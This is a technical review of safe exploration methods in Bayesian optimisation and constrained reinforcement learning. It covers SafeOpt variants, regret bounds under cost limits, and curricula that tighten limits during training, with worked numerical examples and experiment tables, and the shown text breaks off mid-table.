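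The data also come from safe settings, while the roughest behaviour may lie just outside them. The researchers describe a system whose error is multiplied by a number, a, at every step. At a = 0.9999 the error slowly shrinks towards zero, but at a = 1.0001 it grows without limit. They therefore argue for separate estimates in small areas around the tested settings, so that a rough area elsewhere doesn't limit exploration in a smooth one. Close to the edge of the safe region, however, even a small area includes untested settings, and the estimate there depends heavily on how rough the random functions are.

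### Unusual noise and tolerated violations

The usual safety theorem also assumes that large measurement errors are very rare, which may not hold for radar sensors or network delays. The scenario-based method in Tokmak, Schön and Baumann's 2025 paper handles such noise by drawing many samples of it and using the largest as the limit. For one measured quantity at one step, 459 samples give 99% confidence that the next error has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the limit. Keeping the same confidence throughout the search requires more samples as it goes on. The method also requires a way to sample the real noise, and it still assumes that the user knows the norm.

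The method in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) needs neither the norm nor a slope limit, but it allows some violations. The user chooses an acceptable violation rate, and the algorithm adjusts its safety bounds based on whether earlier tests were safe. If the feedback on safety is exact, the share of unsafe tests stays within the chosen rate for any safety function. At a rate of 5%, 10 out of 200 tests could be unsafe.

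If the feedback is noisy, the algorithm is more cautious, and its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability and only if there is a known limit on how often large errors in the feedback occur. The guarantee covers the number of violations but not their severity, so it suits problems where each violation does limited harm. It is of little use if a single violation would destroy the machine.

### Safe but stranded

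An algorithm with valid bounds can still fail to reach the best safe setting. It may settle on doing nothing, or it may explore as far as it safely can and still miss the best setting because the safe region is in separate pieces.

*BOATS* (Dharmaputra, Reckinger and colleagues, 2024), a paper on controlling pressure pulsations in gas turbines, includes an artificial problem with one setting that can range from 0 to 16. Values from 0.5 to 9 and from 12.5 to 15 are safe, and the best value is 14. SafeOpt started in the lower safe range and found the best setting there without a violation, but it never reached 14.

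Better measurements wouldn't have helped. Under SafeOpt's original rule, a setting with safety value g certifies others within a distance of g/L. Since the value falls to zero at 9 and L is the steepest possible slope, the value at a setting x below 9 is at most L × (9 − x). The certified distance is therefore at most 9 − x, so the certified range can't extend past 9. Any L large enough to be safe therefore prevents the jump. Dharmaputra and colleagues used the version of SafeOpt that relies on the Gaussian process alone, and it got stuck in the same way.

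They point out that the algorithm could have found the best setting if its safe starting set had included a point near 14. But somebody would have to know, for example from a simulation, that such a point was safe. The algorithm's own results give no sign that a second safe interval exists.

### Crossing the gap with a backup

SafeOpt assumes that a violation happens instantly and that nobody can intervene once a test begins. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, drop this assumption for robots. A robot usually takes some time to get into trouble, and a monitor can hand control to a backup policy before it does. Their algorithm, GoSafe, works in three stages:

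- It runs SafeOpt from the robot's normal starting state, meaning its position and speed, until there is little left to learn there.
- It starts the robot in other states to find out which policies are safe from which states. This provides a set of backup policies and a map of where each one works.
- It tries policies from anywhere in the range, including ones that may be unsafe, and monitors the robot's state. If the robot reaches the edge of the map, GoSafe switches to a backup policy that is safe from that point.

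If a trial finishes without an intervention, the new policy joins the safe set, and GoSafe returns to the first stage to explore around it. Suppose the settings in the gas-turbine example belonged to a robot like this. A trial at 11 would trigger the backup, but one at 13 might finish normally, and SafeOpt could then move from 13 to 14. The second stage has to come before the third because GoSafe would interrupt nearly every trial if the map were small. When the map grows, GoSafe can retry policies it interrupted earlier.

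Baumann and colleagues prove that GoSafe is as safe as SafeOpt. They also prove that it finds the best policy overall, to within a chosen precision, if that policy keeps the robot inside the part of the map that GoSafe can learn safely. GoSafe would always stop a policy that works well but briefly takes the robot through unfamiliar states.

The researchers tested GoSafe on a real pendulum, a pole on a rotating arm that had to stay upright. The first stage took 20 tests and the second took 100. Most policies in the third stage triggered the backup, but the pole never fell. GoSafe found a second safe region with a policy slightly better than the best one in the first region. An algorithm that merely discouraged violations found a similar policy after 28 tests and 10 failures in one run, and after 18 tests and 7 failures in another. GoSafe avoided those failures but needed more than 100 additional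 tests, for a small gain over SafeOpt. The evidence for its safety is also only experimental, because the researchers used a fixed multiplier of 3.

This approach cannot work when harm is immediate or cannot be reversed once it has begun. The pendulum's sensors took a reading every 20 milliseconds, so a failure that developed in 5 milliseconds could be over before the monitor detected it. A drug dose cannot be taken back once a patient has swallowed it. In such cases, crossing a gap safely requires separate evidence about what is on the other side.

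### When the safe region moves

A setting certified as safe can also become unsafe later, as machines wear out or loads change. SafeOpt never removes a setting from its safe set, so it would go on using that setting.

*Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, 2023) showed on small drones that such changes can make SafeOpt fail, both during the search and after it has chosen a controller. The paper's algorithm, ETSO, compares each result with the model's prediction. If the difference is implausibly large, ETSO discards its data, returns to a backup controller and starts exploring again. In the experiments, ETSO stayed safe through changes that made SafeOpt fail.

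The safety argument for ETSO requires a backup controller that works under all conditions and a change large enough to detect. The controller in use when the change happens must also keep the drone from crashing during the first test afterward, because ETSO can react only after that test. Changes are harder to detect during exploration, when the algorithm deliberately tests settings with uncertain results and so must allow larger prediction errors before reacting. Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024) object in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* that a trigger like ETSO's may not respond reliably.

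TVSafeOpt doesn't need to detect changes. It assumes a known limit on how much the safety value can change per time step and widens its bounds by that amount at every step, so it automatically becomes more cautious as its evidence ages. It also subtracts the same amount from the lower bound when it certifies a setting as safe. Suppose a setting has a lower bound of 0.3, the threshold is 0, and the safety value can fall by 0.05 per step. Without new evidence, the setting stays certified for five more steps and then drops out of the safe set.

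Li and colleagues prove that every setting in TVSafeOpt's safe set is safe at each step with high probability, and TVSafeOpt remained safe in a realistic simulation of gas compressors. The proof no longer applies if a sudden fault changes the safety value by more than the assumed limit. Setting a very high limit protects against such faults, but makes certificates expire sooner, and the safe set may become empty. If that happens, TVSafeOpt stops even if safe settings still exist, which is a serious problem for a machine that has to keep running.

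## What does the caution cost in learning speed and performance?

A learner that tries only what it can show to be safe loses reward while it runs a mediocre baseline policy to collect evidence. It may also settle further below the cost limit than safety requires. For problems with a finite list of states and actions, researchers have worked out how fast the loss must grow, and this rate depends mainly on how much room there is below the limit. No comparably exact theory exists for neural networks, but in recent experiments a safety margin halved the reward in one setting and barely reduced it in another.

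### Regret and the room to explore

Regret is the total reward lost over T episodes compared with running the best safe policy throughout. If the learner always runs a baseline that earns 2 points less per episode than that policy, its regret after 10,000 episodes is 20,000 and keeps growing at the same rate. The methods below do better because their regret grows more slowly than T, so their average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

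The theory uses two margins. The starting margin, d, is the cost limit minus the expected cost of the known baseline. (In earlier formulas, d was the limit itself.) The Slater margin, ρ, is the most by which any policy's expected cost could fall below the limit. If the limit is 0.5 per episode, the baseline's expected cost is 0.45 and the safest possible policy's is 0, then d is 0.05 and ρ is 0.5. The learner knows d at the start but usually not ρ.

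When d is small, the learner has to explore cautiously, because even a little experimentation could push its expected cost over the limit. A very cautious baseline has a large d, which leaves more room to explore. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, point out that many real applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. For example, a delivery robot can stay parked, but a drone already in the air has no such option.

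### Running only the baseline at first

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, present an algorithm called OptPess-LP, which is optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about safety costs. It starts with a baseline whose expected cost is known. Before each episode, it does the following:

- It uses all the data so far to estimate the reward and cost of each action and the probability of each result.
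- It adds an allowance for uncertainty to every cost. The allowance shrinks as the learner gains experience of an action.
- If the baseline's pessimistic cost is at or above the halfway point between its true cost and the limit, it runs the baseline again.
- Otherwise, it considers every policy whose pessimistic cost is within the limit and runs the one with the highest optimistic reward.

The baseline policy has to pass a test, even though it is known to be safe, because its pessimistic cost shows how well the learner understands its environment. Once that cost is below the halfway point, policies slightly different from the baseline also pass, and the learner can start moving away from it.

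Suppose the limit is 0.5, the baseline costs 0.4, and the total allowance after n episodes is 1/√n. The margin between the baseline and the limit is 0.1, and the allowance must fall below half of that, 0.05, which takes about 400 episodes. If the baseline costs 0.2 instead, the margin triples to 0.3 and the allowance only has to fall to 0.15, which takes about 45 episodes, a ninth as many. Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound of the same form on the number of baseline-only episodes, which grows as 1/d² when the margin d is below 1.

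The actual allowance is much larger than in this example, because small errors in predicting the next state can add up over an episode. The formula multiplies the basic uncertainty by 1 + (steps per episode × number of states), which is 201 for a problem with 10 steps and 20 states.

The best policy may take a long time to pass the safety test. To keep the learner from settling on a worse one, OptPess-LP adds a large reward bonus for unfamiliar actions, which is larger when d is small. The learner therefore explores the uncertain parts of the region it can already show to be safe, and the data it collects expand that region.

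With high probability, OptPess-LP never runs a policy whose expected cost exceeds the limit, and its regret grows as the square root of the number of episodes. Regret grows at the same rate for several earlier methods, but their guarantees allow total violations to grow at that rate too. Ignoring constants, that allows about 100 units of excess cost after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million. In exchange for avoiding these violations, OptPess-LP has a regret bound that is larger by a factor proportional to 1/d and depends more heavily on the episode length or the number of states.

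Better statistics can reduce how much caution slows learning and lowers performance, without weakening the safety guarantee. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) analyses how errors in predicting the next state affect a policy's total cost. An earlier method multiplied its measure of this uncertainty by 2H, where H is the episode length. The paper's method, DOPE+, multiplies it by 8√H and adds further terms. For an episode of 1,000 steps, the multiplier falls from 2,000 to about 253.

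DOPE+ also guarantees zero violations. When the baseline's margin is a sizeable fraction of H, its regret bound exceeds the minimum for learning without a safety constraint by only a factor of √S, where S is the number of states, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With a margin that large, caution need not slow learning much, at least in theory.

### Mixing the baseline with something new

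OptPess-LP tries a new policy only when its pessimistic cost is within the limit. Stradi and colleagues' algorithm, safe optimistic policy search (S-OPS), can start sooner. It picks a promising candidate that might be safe, then decides at random before each episode whether to run the baseline or the candidate. If the candidate's pessimistic cost is above the limit, the probability of running the baseline is:

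(candidate's pessimistic cost − limit) / (candidate's pessimistic cost − baseline's cost)

Suppose the limit is 0.5, the baseline costs 0.4, and the candidate's pessimistic cost is 0.9. The probability of using the baseline is then 0.4/0.5, or 80%, and the expected cost of the mixture is at most 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5. The table also shows the result for a safer baseline that costs 0.1.

| Candidate's pessimistic cost | Baseline use if it costs 0.4 | Baseline use if it costs 0.1 |
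|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 80% | 50% |
| 0.70 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.60 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.55 | 33% | 11% |
| 0.50 or less | 0% | 0% |

No one has to write a relaxation schedule, because each run of the candidate gives the learner more data about it. If the candidate is safe, its pessimistic cost falls and it runs more often. If it is unsafe, the algorithm eventually has enough data to rule it out and chooses another.

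A small starting margin slows this process. A learner that uses the baseline 80% of the time runs it four times, on average, for each run of the candidate. If the baseline's cost is 0.45 instead of 0.4, the margin halves and the average rises to eight. The baseline runs provide little information about the candidate's unfamiliar actions, so the learner needs about twice as long to collect the same evidence.

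S-OPS keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode, but only as calculated before the random choice of policy. In one episode out of five in the first example, the learner runs a policy whose true expected cost could be as high as 0.9. This is acceptable if the cost is money or wear on a machine. If the cost is the chance of a fatal accident, the limit bounds the average risk to people but not the risk in the episodes when the candidate runs.

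### Looking for a better baseline first

The original analysis of S-OPS gave a regret bound of order √T/d² for margins d below 1. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, improve this to √T/d by accounting for how often the candidate runs. They also show that a learner can avoid most of the dependence on d by first looking for a baseline with a larger margin.

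Their algorithm, MA-OPS, calculates the largest margin that any policy could have if all the uncertainty turned out favourably. It then makes a pessimistic estimate of the margin of the policy that looks safest. Until the pessimistic estimate reaches half the optimistic one, it collects more data about that policy, using the mixing rule to stay within the limit. The policy then becomes the new baseline, with a margin of at least ρ/2, even though the algorithm was not given ρ. MA-OPS then runs S-OPS from this baseline.

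Ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is at most:

√T/ρ + 1/(d × ρ)

The second term comes from the search and doesn't grow with T. For 10,000 episodes, with ρ = 0.5 and d = 0.05, the first term is 100/0.5 = 200 and the second is 1/0.025 = 40, for a total of 240. The bound for S-OPS, which keeps its original baseline, is 100/0.05 = 2,000. After a million episodes, the totals are 2,040 and 20,000. Starting with very little room to explore can therefore be a one-off penalty if the learner looks for more room before it looks for more reward.

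These figures are guaranteed upper limits, so actual regret could be much lower for both methods. They also leave out the size of the problem. The full bound multiplies the first term by the number of states and the square root of the number of actions, and the second by the number of actions and the cube of the number of states. With 10 states and 4 actions, those factors are 20 and 4,000, and the second, one-off term would remain the larger of the two until about 16 million episodes. The search may go much faster in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will be short.

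Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm with the same safety guarantee can improve the bound's dependence on T, d and ρ by more than logarithmic factors. This lower bound holds only for ρ up to 1/8, so it doesn't apply to the example above.

The safety requirement slows the search by limiting how much evidence the learner can gather per episode, so a cleverer algorithm can't avoid the delay. Suppose two untried actions both earn much more than the baseline, but one is well within the limit, the other is well over it, and the learner can't tell which is which. To be safe in either case, it can use the two actions in only about d/ρ of its episodes. Each use provides evidence proportional to ρ², so the evidence per episode is proportional to d × ρ. With d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the learner can experiment in roughly 10% of episodes and needs on the order of 1,000 episodes to tell the actions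 apart. During that time it mostly earns what the baseline earns.

The first term has a similar explanation. It is hard to tell an action whose cost is exactly at the limit from one whose cost is slightly over it. Until a safe learner can tell them apart, it has to mix in a worse but safer action, and it needs a smaller share of that action when ρ is larger.

All of these results assume finitely many states and actions, and a baseline with a known limit on its expected cost. They also require the environment's behaviour and the average costs to stay the same across episodes. Zuo and Stradi's version lets rewards change arbitrarily and measures regret against the best single safe policy in hindsight.

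### When nobody knows a safe policy

Without a known safe policy, a learner can't guarantee both zero violations and regret that grows more slowly than T. Stradi and colleagues cite an earlier proof that this is impossible even in very simple problems, because the first few choices are guesses. The learner can still keep its total violations from growing indefinitely.

Stradi and colleagues' method for this case, CV-OPS, takes a limited number of episodes to find a safe policy, then uses that policy as the baseline for S-OPS. The upper bound on total violations is of order 1/ρ⁴. Ignoring constants, the bound is 16 when ρ is 0.5 and 10,000 when ρ is 0.1, so the search can be very dangerous if even the safest policy is close to the limit.

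Another option is to train against a limit that is stricter than the real one and relax it over time. Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, subtracts a safety margin from the real limit and shrinks that margin roughly as 1/√k, where k is the number of episodes so far. It adjusts a penalty weight to enforce the stricter limit. Early on, the margin can be so large that no policy meets the stricter limit, and the algorithm violates the real limit in its first episodes. The total violation stays below a constant however long training lasts, and regret still grows as the square root of the number of episodes.

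However, that total counts episodes below the limit as credit against episodes above it. Running a power grid cool on Monday doesn't undo the damage from overheating it on Tuesday. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, therefore use a stricter measure that adds up only the violations. Liu and colleagues' argument fails under this measure because it relies on the total margin offsetting the total error.

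Zuo and colleagues' algorithm, FlexDOME, shrinks its margin no faster than the errors in each episode shrink, so total violations stay nearly constant, growing at most logarithmically. They derived the schedule by balancing the bounds on regret and violations, since lowering one raises the other. The algorithm also rewards randomness in the policy's choices and discourages large penalty weights. Both measures reduce oscillations that could otherwise carry the policy across the margin.

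FlexDOME's guaranteed regret is much higher than that of the methods above, growing as T^(5/6), which is 100,000 after a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for √T. Part of the difference is a tradeoff for a stronger guarantee about the end of training. FlexDOME guarantees that the *final* policy approaches the best one, while the methods that achieve √T under the strict measure guarantee this only for an average of the policies they ran. FlexDOME also improves on both the regret and the violations of the best earlier method with a guarantee for the final policy, where each grew as T^(6/7), or about 139,000 after a million episodes.

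### Staying close to a default's performance

Sometimes the harm to avoid is poor performance itself. For example, a company testing new versions of a web page may want to limit its losses compared with the current one. Researchers study this as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and its choices don't affect later situations. Liu and colleagues describe *conservative* bandits, in which the learner's total reward must stay above a fixed percentage of what a baseline would have earned.

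Suppose a company's current page earns $10 a day, and the company requires total earnings to stay at or above 90% of what that page alone would have earned. After 99 days with the current page, the company has earned $990. It can then test a new page for up to 11 days even if that page earns nothing, because 90% of the current page's earnings over 110 days is also $990. If the new page earns $8 a day, the test can last 99 days. If it earns at least $9 a day, the test can continue indefinitely.

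The allowance for experiments therefore grows with time spent on the default and with the success of earlier experiments. At first, the learner must assume the worst payoff, so its early tests are short. The rule suits losses that later gains can offset. It would be a poor rule for collisions, because it would allow a crash after a long safe record.

### How much a strict limit costs a neural network

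The theory covers only small, simple problems, so experiments are needed to measure how much caution slows learning or reduces performance in neural networks. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, trained simulated robots under limits suited to each task, then repeated the training with a limit of 20 for every task. The table shows the results for PPO-Lagrangian, which had access to the true costs.

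| Task | Stricter limit | Reward | Looser limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 | 20 | 2,803 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 | 20 | 3,075 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 | 20 | 6,248 |
| Push | 20 | 1.81 | 35 | 4.77 |
| Button | 20 | 2.62 | 40 | 8.96 |

On the three running tasks, a limit four times as strict reduced reward by 7% or less. On Push, where a robot moves a box past obstacles, lowering the limit from 35 to 20 reduced reward by 62%. On Button, where the robot has to press the right button among moving obstacles, halving the limit reduced reward by 71%. The researchers say that returns on both tasks "fell to near zero" for all four methods tested. That slightly overstates the drop for PPO-Lagrangian, but every method ended with a low or negative reward.

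A designer who doesn't know which kind of task they have could therefore lose either very little or most of the reward by choosing a strict limit. Each of these runs kept its limit fixed throughout, so the results don't show whether a policy trained with a limit of 20 would recover if the limit later rose to 40. Simmer's tests raised the budget during training, and final rewards were mostly close to those with a constant budget.

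In the same experiments, a method called RLSF greatly overestimated danger and earned less than PPO-Lagrangian. RLSF was one of three methods that had to learn the costs from comparisons between episodes and from labels marking episodes as safe or unsafe. On Goal, a navigation task with a cost limit of 20, it estimated its policy's cost at about 90 when the true cost was 8.2. It earned 5.8 points, compared with 23.5 for PPO-Lagrangian, whose cost was almost exactly at the limit. On HalfCheetah, RLSF also stayed well below the limit but still earned 80% as much as PPO-Lagrangian.

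A moderate correction can reduce reward much less. Li and colleagues' own method has a setting that pushes the estimated cost of unsafe episodes further above the limit. With the setting at 0, the policy exceeded the limit on Goal, with a cost of 28.1 and a reward of 24.6. At 1, the cost fell to 18.5 and the reward to 23.4. At 2, they fell to 16.5 and 22.5. The method starts with a fixed value and relaxes it if the share of episodes it predicts to be unsafe exceeds the share labelled unsafe.

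### Making the margin depend on the amount of data

Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, calculate a safety margin from the amount of data behind each update. They train a policy in thousands of copies of a simulation at once. Each copy runs for only 10 of an episode's 1,000 steps between updates, and different copies are at different stages of the episode, so the algorithm can combine their costs to estimate the cost of a whole episode. It then requires:

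estimated cost + allowance for sampling error + correction for outdated starting positions ≤ limit

The correction is needed because earlier versions of the policy partly determined where each copy is. The correction made little difference in the tests, where most of the caution came from the allowance for sampling error. The main term of that allowance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies, so using 16 times as many copies reduces it to a quarter.

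The table shows results, averaged over eight random seeds, for a simulated robot that had to reach a series of goals with a cost limit of 25.

| Parallel copies | Reward without margin | Cost without margin | Reward with margin | Cost with margin | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 14.57 | 27.08 | 7.56 | 13.88 | 48% |
| 4,000 | 17.28 | 26.27 | 13.42 | 20.00 | 22% |
| 8,000 | 21.23 | 27.02 | 18.83 | 21.19 | 11% |
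| 16,000 | 23.07 | 25.73 | 22.30 | 22.66 | 3% |
| 32,000 | 23.81 | 25.07 | 23.43 | 23.06 | 2% |

Without the margin, average costs were over the limit at every scale, so some reward had to be given up to comply. With 2,000 copies, however, the margin lowered the average cost to little more than half the limit, and much of the lost reward came from being more cautious than necessary. With 32,000 copies and the margin, the policy stayed within the limit and lost almost no reward.

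The reward also depends on how a team collects the data. Lim and Yoo compared two ways of quadrupling the data for each update. With the margin, running 8,000 copies for 10 steps each gave a reward of 18.83, while running 2,000 copies for 40 steps gave 16.43. More copies provide more independent samples of each stage of the episode, which allows a smaller margin.

A margin can also appear to sacrifice little reward because it omits a source of error. Another version of the algorithm estimated costs with a neural network instead of adding up observed costs. With 2,000 copies, this version lost only 12% of its reward to the margin, but it exceeded the limit in several of the other tests. The margin covered sampling error but not errors in the network's predictions. Lim and Yoo acknowledge that covering those errors could make training more conservative, as could applying separate margins to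 several safety limits at once.

Extra copies are easy to add in a simulator, where violations hurt nobody. A team training on a few real robots would have far fewer independent samples for each update, so a margin calculated this way would probably reduce reward much more.

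## Is it better to start permissive and tighten?

When violations during training hurt nobody, a team can start with loose limits and tighten them until they match the limits that will apply in real use. Several research groups have tested this approach, mostly with good results, but in the same experiments a policy sometimes kept a dangerous behavior it had learned while the limits were loose.

### How a strict limit hides a good policy

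A new policy acts almost at random, so it has to reach a success by chance before it can learn from one. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) gives an example of how rare a strict limit can make those successes. The policy turns left or right 12 times in a row and ends at one of 4,096 points. Every end point earns a reward, but the cost rises from left to right, and only the leftmost point is within the limit. An episode over the limit scores zero. A random policy therefore succeeds once in 4,096 attempts on average, and it learns nothing from the failures because they all have the same score.

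Their method starts with a limit loose enough to accept the left half of the end points. The policy scores whenever its first turn is left, so it soon learns that turn. The limit then tightens to accept only the leftmost quarter, which teaches the second turn, and so on. The researchers prove that the number of attempts grows as the cube of the number of turns. Under the strict limit, the number of attempts doubles with every extra turn. For 30 turns, ignoring constants, their method takes 27,000 attempts, compared with about a billion under the strict limit.

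The proof relies on costs that rise from left to right. Every looser limit then points the policy towards the final answer, but this doesn't hold for every task.

### Cost limits that fall during training

Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2024), in *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a general learning problem with two CMDPs, one for training and one for deployment, that differ only in their cost limits. The training limit is at least as high as the deployment limit, and in a harmless simulator it can be infinite. Only the final policy has to meet the deployment limit. The researchers compare this to training rescue workers who will have three minutes in freezing water. The trainees can practise in warmer water, where they have 15 minutes, and work their way down to three.

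Their method, the cost-limit curriculum, comes in fixed and adaptive versions. The simplest fixed version lowers the limit in a straight line:

current limit = p × deployment limit + (1 − p) × starting limit

Here p is the share of training completed. If the limit starts at 75 and ends at 25, it is 50 at the halfway point. Shperberg and colleagues also tried a cosine schedule, which stays loose for longer, and an exponential one, which tightens sooner. At the halfway point, the limit would be about 60 with the cosine schedule and about 44 with the exponential one.

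A fixed schedule lets a team estimate the total cost in advance. With the straight-line schedule, the limits over 1,000 episodes add up to about 50,000, compared with 25,000 for a constant limit of 25. A team that can accept only 40,000 could start at 55 instead of 75. The team also has to add any overshoot beyond the current limit. The researchers derive a bound on this overshoot for CPO, the algorithm that enforces the limit at each update, but CPO often exceeds its limit in practice.

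The adaptive version waits for the policy to settle before changing the limit. It compares average reward and cost over a recent block of episodes with the block before. If either has changed by more than about 10%, the policy is still learning and the limit stays where it is. If the policy has settled within the limit, the new limit is set slightly below the policy's actual cost. For instance, if the limit is 75 and the policy settles at a cost of 45, the limit drops to just under 45. If the policy has settled above the limit, the algorithm adds random noise to the policy's behaviour to help it move away from that solution.

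### Two river crossings

Shperberg and colleagues illustrate the benefit and the danger with RiverGrid, a small grid world in which an agent has to reach a goal without stepping on too many river tiles.

In one grid, every route to the goal crosses at least five river tiles, which is also the most the limit allows. The best policy is to walk straight across. When CPO and PPO-Lagrangian were trained under that limit from the start, both ended with an agent that never moved. Standing still obeys the limit, while an agent that wanders in the river soon breaks it. Under all three fixed schedules, both algorithms learned to cross.

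In the other grid, the limit is one tile, and the agent can reach the goal by walking around the water. Strict training and the adaptive schedule each found this route with both algorithms. All three fixed tightening schedules ended with a policy that broke the limit, even though the limit had fallen to one tile by then.

The grids differ in what the policy learns under the loose limit. In the five-tile grid, it learns a clumsy version of the right crossing and only has to remove the wasted steps. In the one-tile grid, wading and walking around are different routes, so a policy that has learned to wade has to learn to walk around instead. Small updates may not be enough for that change, because a route halfway between the two may be no better than either. These are single toy examples, so they show what can happen but not how often.

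### Tests on simulated robots

The researchers then trained a simulated wheeled robot on crowded versions of Safety Gym's Goal, Push and Button tasks. Each run lasted 10 million steps, with the full limit in force for the last 500,000, and they repeated every combination with five random seeds. The table gives the increase in reward over the same algorithm trained under the deployment limit throughout, and each range covers the three tasks.

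| Schedule | Gain over PPO-Lagrangian | Gain over CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10% to 300% | 3% to 30% |
| Straight line | 20% to 600% | 5% to 60% |
| Cosine | 20% to 400% | 10% to 40% |
| Adaptive | 40% to 900% | 15% to 80% |

Every schedule beat strict training on every task, and the adaptive one did best throughout. The largest percentages may exaggerate the practical gain, because even a small improvement is a large percentage increase over a policy that earns almost nothing. The PPO-Lagrangian results also deserve more weight than the CPO results in the right-hand column. The PPO-Lagrangian policies met the final limit with and without a schedule, but CPO policies often exceeded it either way, so many of the CPO gains come from policies that nobody should deploy.

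Looser limits also led to higher cost during training, especially with the cosine schedule. That is acceptable if, as the study assumes, training is harmless or an accurate simulator exists, but the study doesn't test what happens when neither is true.

### An extra budget at the start

In *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) loosen the limit more selectively. Their algorithm, ESB-CPO, mainly gives extra budget to updates that move the policy away from unsafe situations, and it tightens the constraint on updates that take more risks. The extra budget is proportional to α/(1 − α), where α falls from almost 1 towards 0 during training. This factor drops from 9 when α is 0.9 to about 0.11 when α is 0.1.

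On four simulated tasks, ESB-CPO's reward roughly matched or exceeded that of the best constrained method it was compared with. On a task where a drone flies in circles, its early reward and level of unsafe behavior were close to those of an algorithm with no safety limit, and its unsafe behavior then fell gradually to the limit. By the end of training, unsafe behavior was at or very near the limit on all four tasks. Without the extra budget, reward dropped significantly and unsafe behavior fell slightly, so some of the gain came from using more of the allowance.

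Their most telling result comes from a four-legged robot with a limit so loose that a policy trained without it would nearly have met it. Some of the standard methods still earned much less reward than the unconstrained policy. A limit that hardly matters at the end of training can therefore impair learning at the beginning, when the policy is still clumsy.

But loosening doesn't always help. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano, tests four fixed limits on motor power. With the algorithm CPO, the two strictest limits led to less accurate playing. With CUP, the loosest limit gave the least accurate playing. The test used three seeds and 5 million training steps, and neither algorithm met the strictest limit in that time.

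### Starting from a policy that is already unsafe

Starting with a permissive limit and tightening it can also reduce violations during training when the first policy is far over the final limit. In that case, enforcing the final limit from the start makes the penalty weight λ and the costs oscillate.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, replace the sudden demand with a target that starts at the policy's current cost and shrinks smoothly to the real limit. If costs are steady at the start, the target at time t is:

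limit + (starting cost − limit) × (1 + ct) × e^(−ct)

The number c sets how quickly the target tightens. With a limit of 25, a starting cost of 85 and c = 0.1, the target is about 69 at t = 10, 49 at t = 20 and 27 at t = 50. The method also estimates the disturbances that push costs off target, such as noise and policy changes, and adjusts λ to compensate.

The researchers tested each part separately on a task where a simulated racing car must reach a goal. The violation rate is the proportion of training in which the cost exceeded the real limit.

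| Method, with PPO | Violation rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moving penalty weight | 84% | 53.4 |
| PID Lagrangian | 79% | 46.4 |
| Full ADRC method | 33% | 21.2 |
| ADRC without the shrinking target | 65% | 36.4 |

Removing the gradual target roughly doubled the violation rate. The policy was over the limit 33% to 34% of the time when c, which sets the speed of tightening, was 0.05 or 0.1, and 63% of the time when it was 0.25. Because the method still broke the limit in a third of training, it suits teams that don't already have a safe policy, which would be a much better starting point.

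### Learning from the worst episodes only

Caution can also mean risk aversion, in which training concentrates on the worst outcomes. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) uses a maze with a short route and a long one to show how this can stop learning altogether. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step, up to 32. The short route crosses a zone where a guard is present 20% of the time and takes away an average of 32 points. The average loss to the guard is only 6.4 points per crossing, so the short route has the better average score, but the long route is better for avoiding very bad results.

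The standard risk-averse method collects 400 episodes at a time and learns only from the worst 20 (5%). In most rounds, all 20 had wandered around without meeting the guard or reaching the target. They all scored −32, so the algorithm had nothing to learn from. In some rounds, up to half of the 400 episodes took the long route, but these were never among the worst 20, so the algorithm didn't learn from them. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success". They prove that once enough episodes share the same bad score, the algorithm is extremely unlikely to get unstuck. In one example, the chance is below 1 in 10 million even after a million training steps.

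Their remedy starts by learning from every episode, then linearly narrows to the worst 5% of episodes by four-fifths of the way through training. This cured the blindness but produced the wrong policy. The short route looked best while training was risk-neutral, and the policy kept taking it after training became risk-averse. Starting from a policy trained in the ordinary way also led to the short route.

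The policy learned the long route only when the researchers also made the guard appear more often and impose larger penalties in the simulator. It could then learn from successful episodes while still encountering danger often. In a driving game, the combined method reduced penalties in the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the alternatives. The method requires a simulator in which designers can increase the dangers, and they must know which dangers to increase.

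### Shorter answers from language models

A permissive start is best suited to settings where a violation is merely inconvenient. Tzannetos and colleagues tested their method on language models that had to solve maths problems within a strict limit on answer length. A model earned a reward only if its answer was correct and short enough. For each problem, the algorithm used the tightest limit at which the model would still have succeeded in at least half of its recent attempts, but never one stricter than the final limit. The table shows results for a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a laptop. Length is in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

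| Training | Answer length | Response time | Correct | Correct and within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 138 | 7.5 s | 77% | 0% |
| No length limit | 121 | 8.1 s | 91% | 0% |
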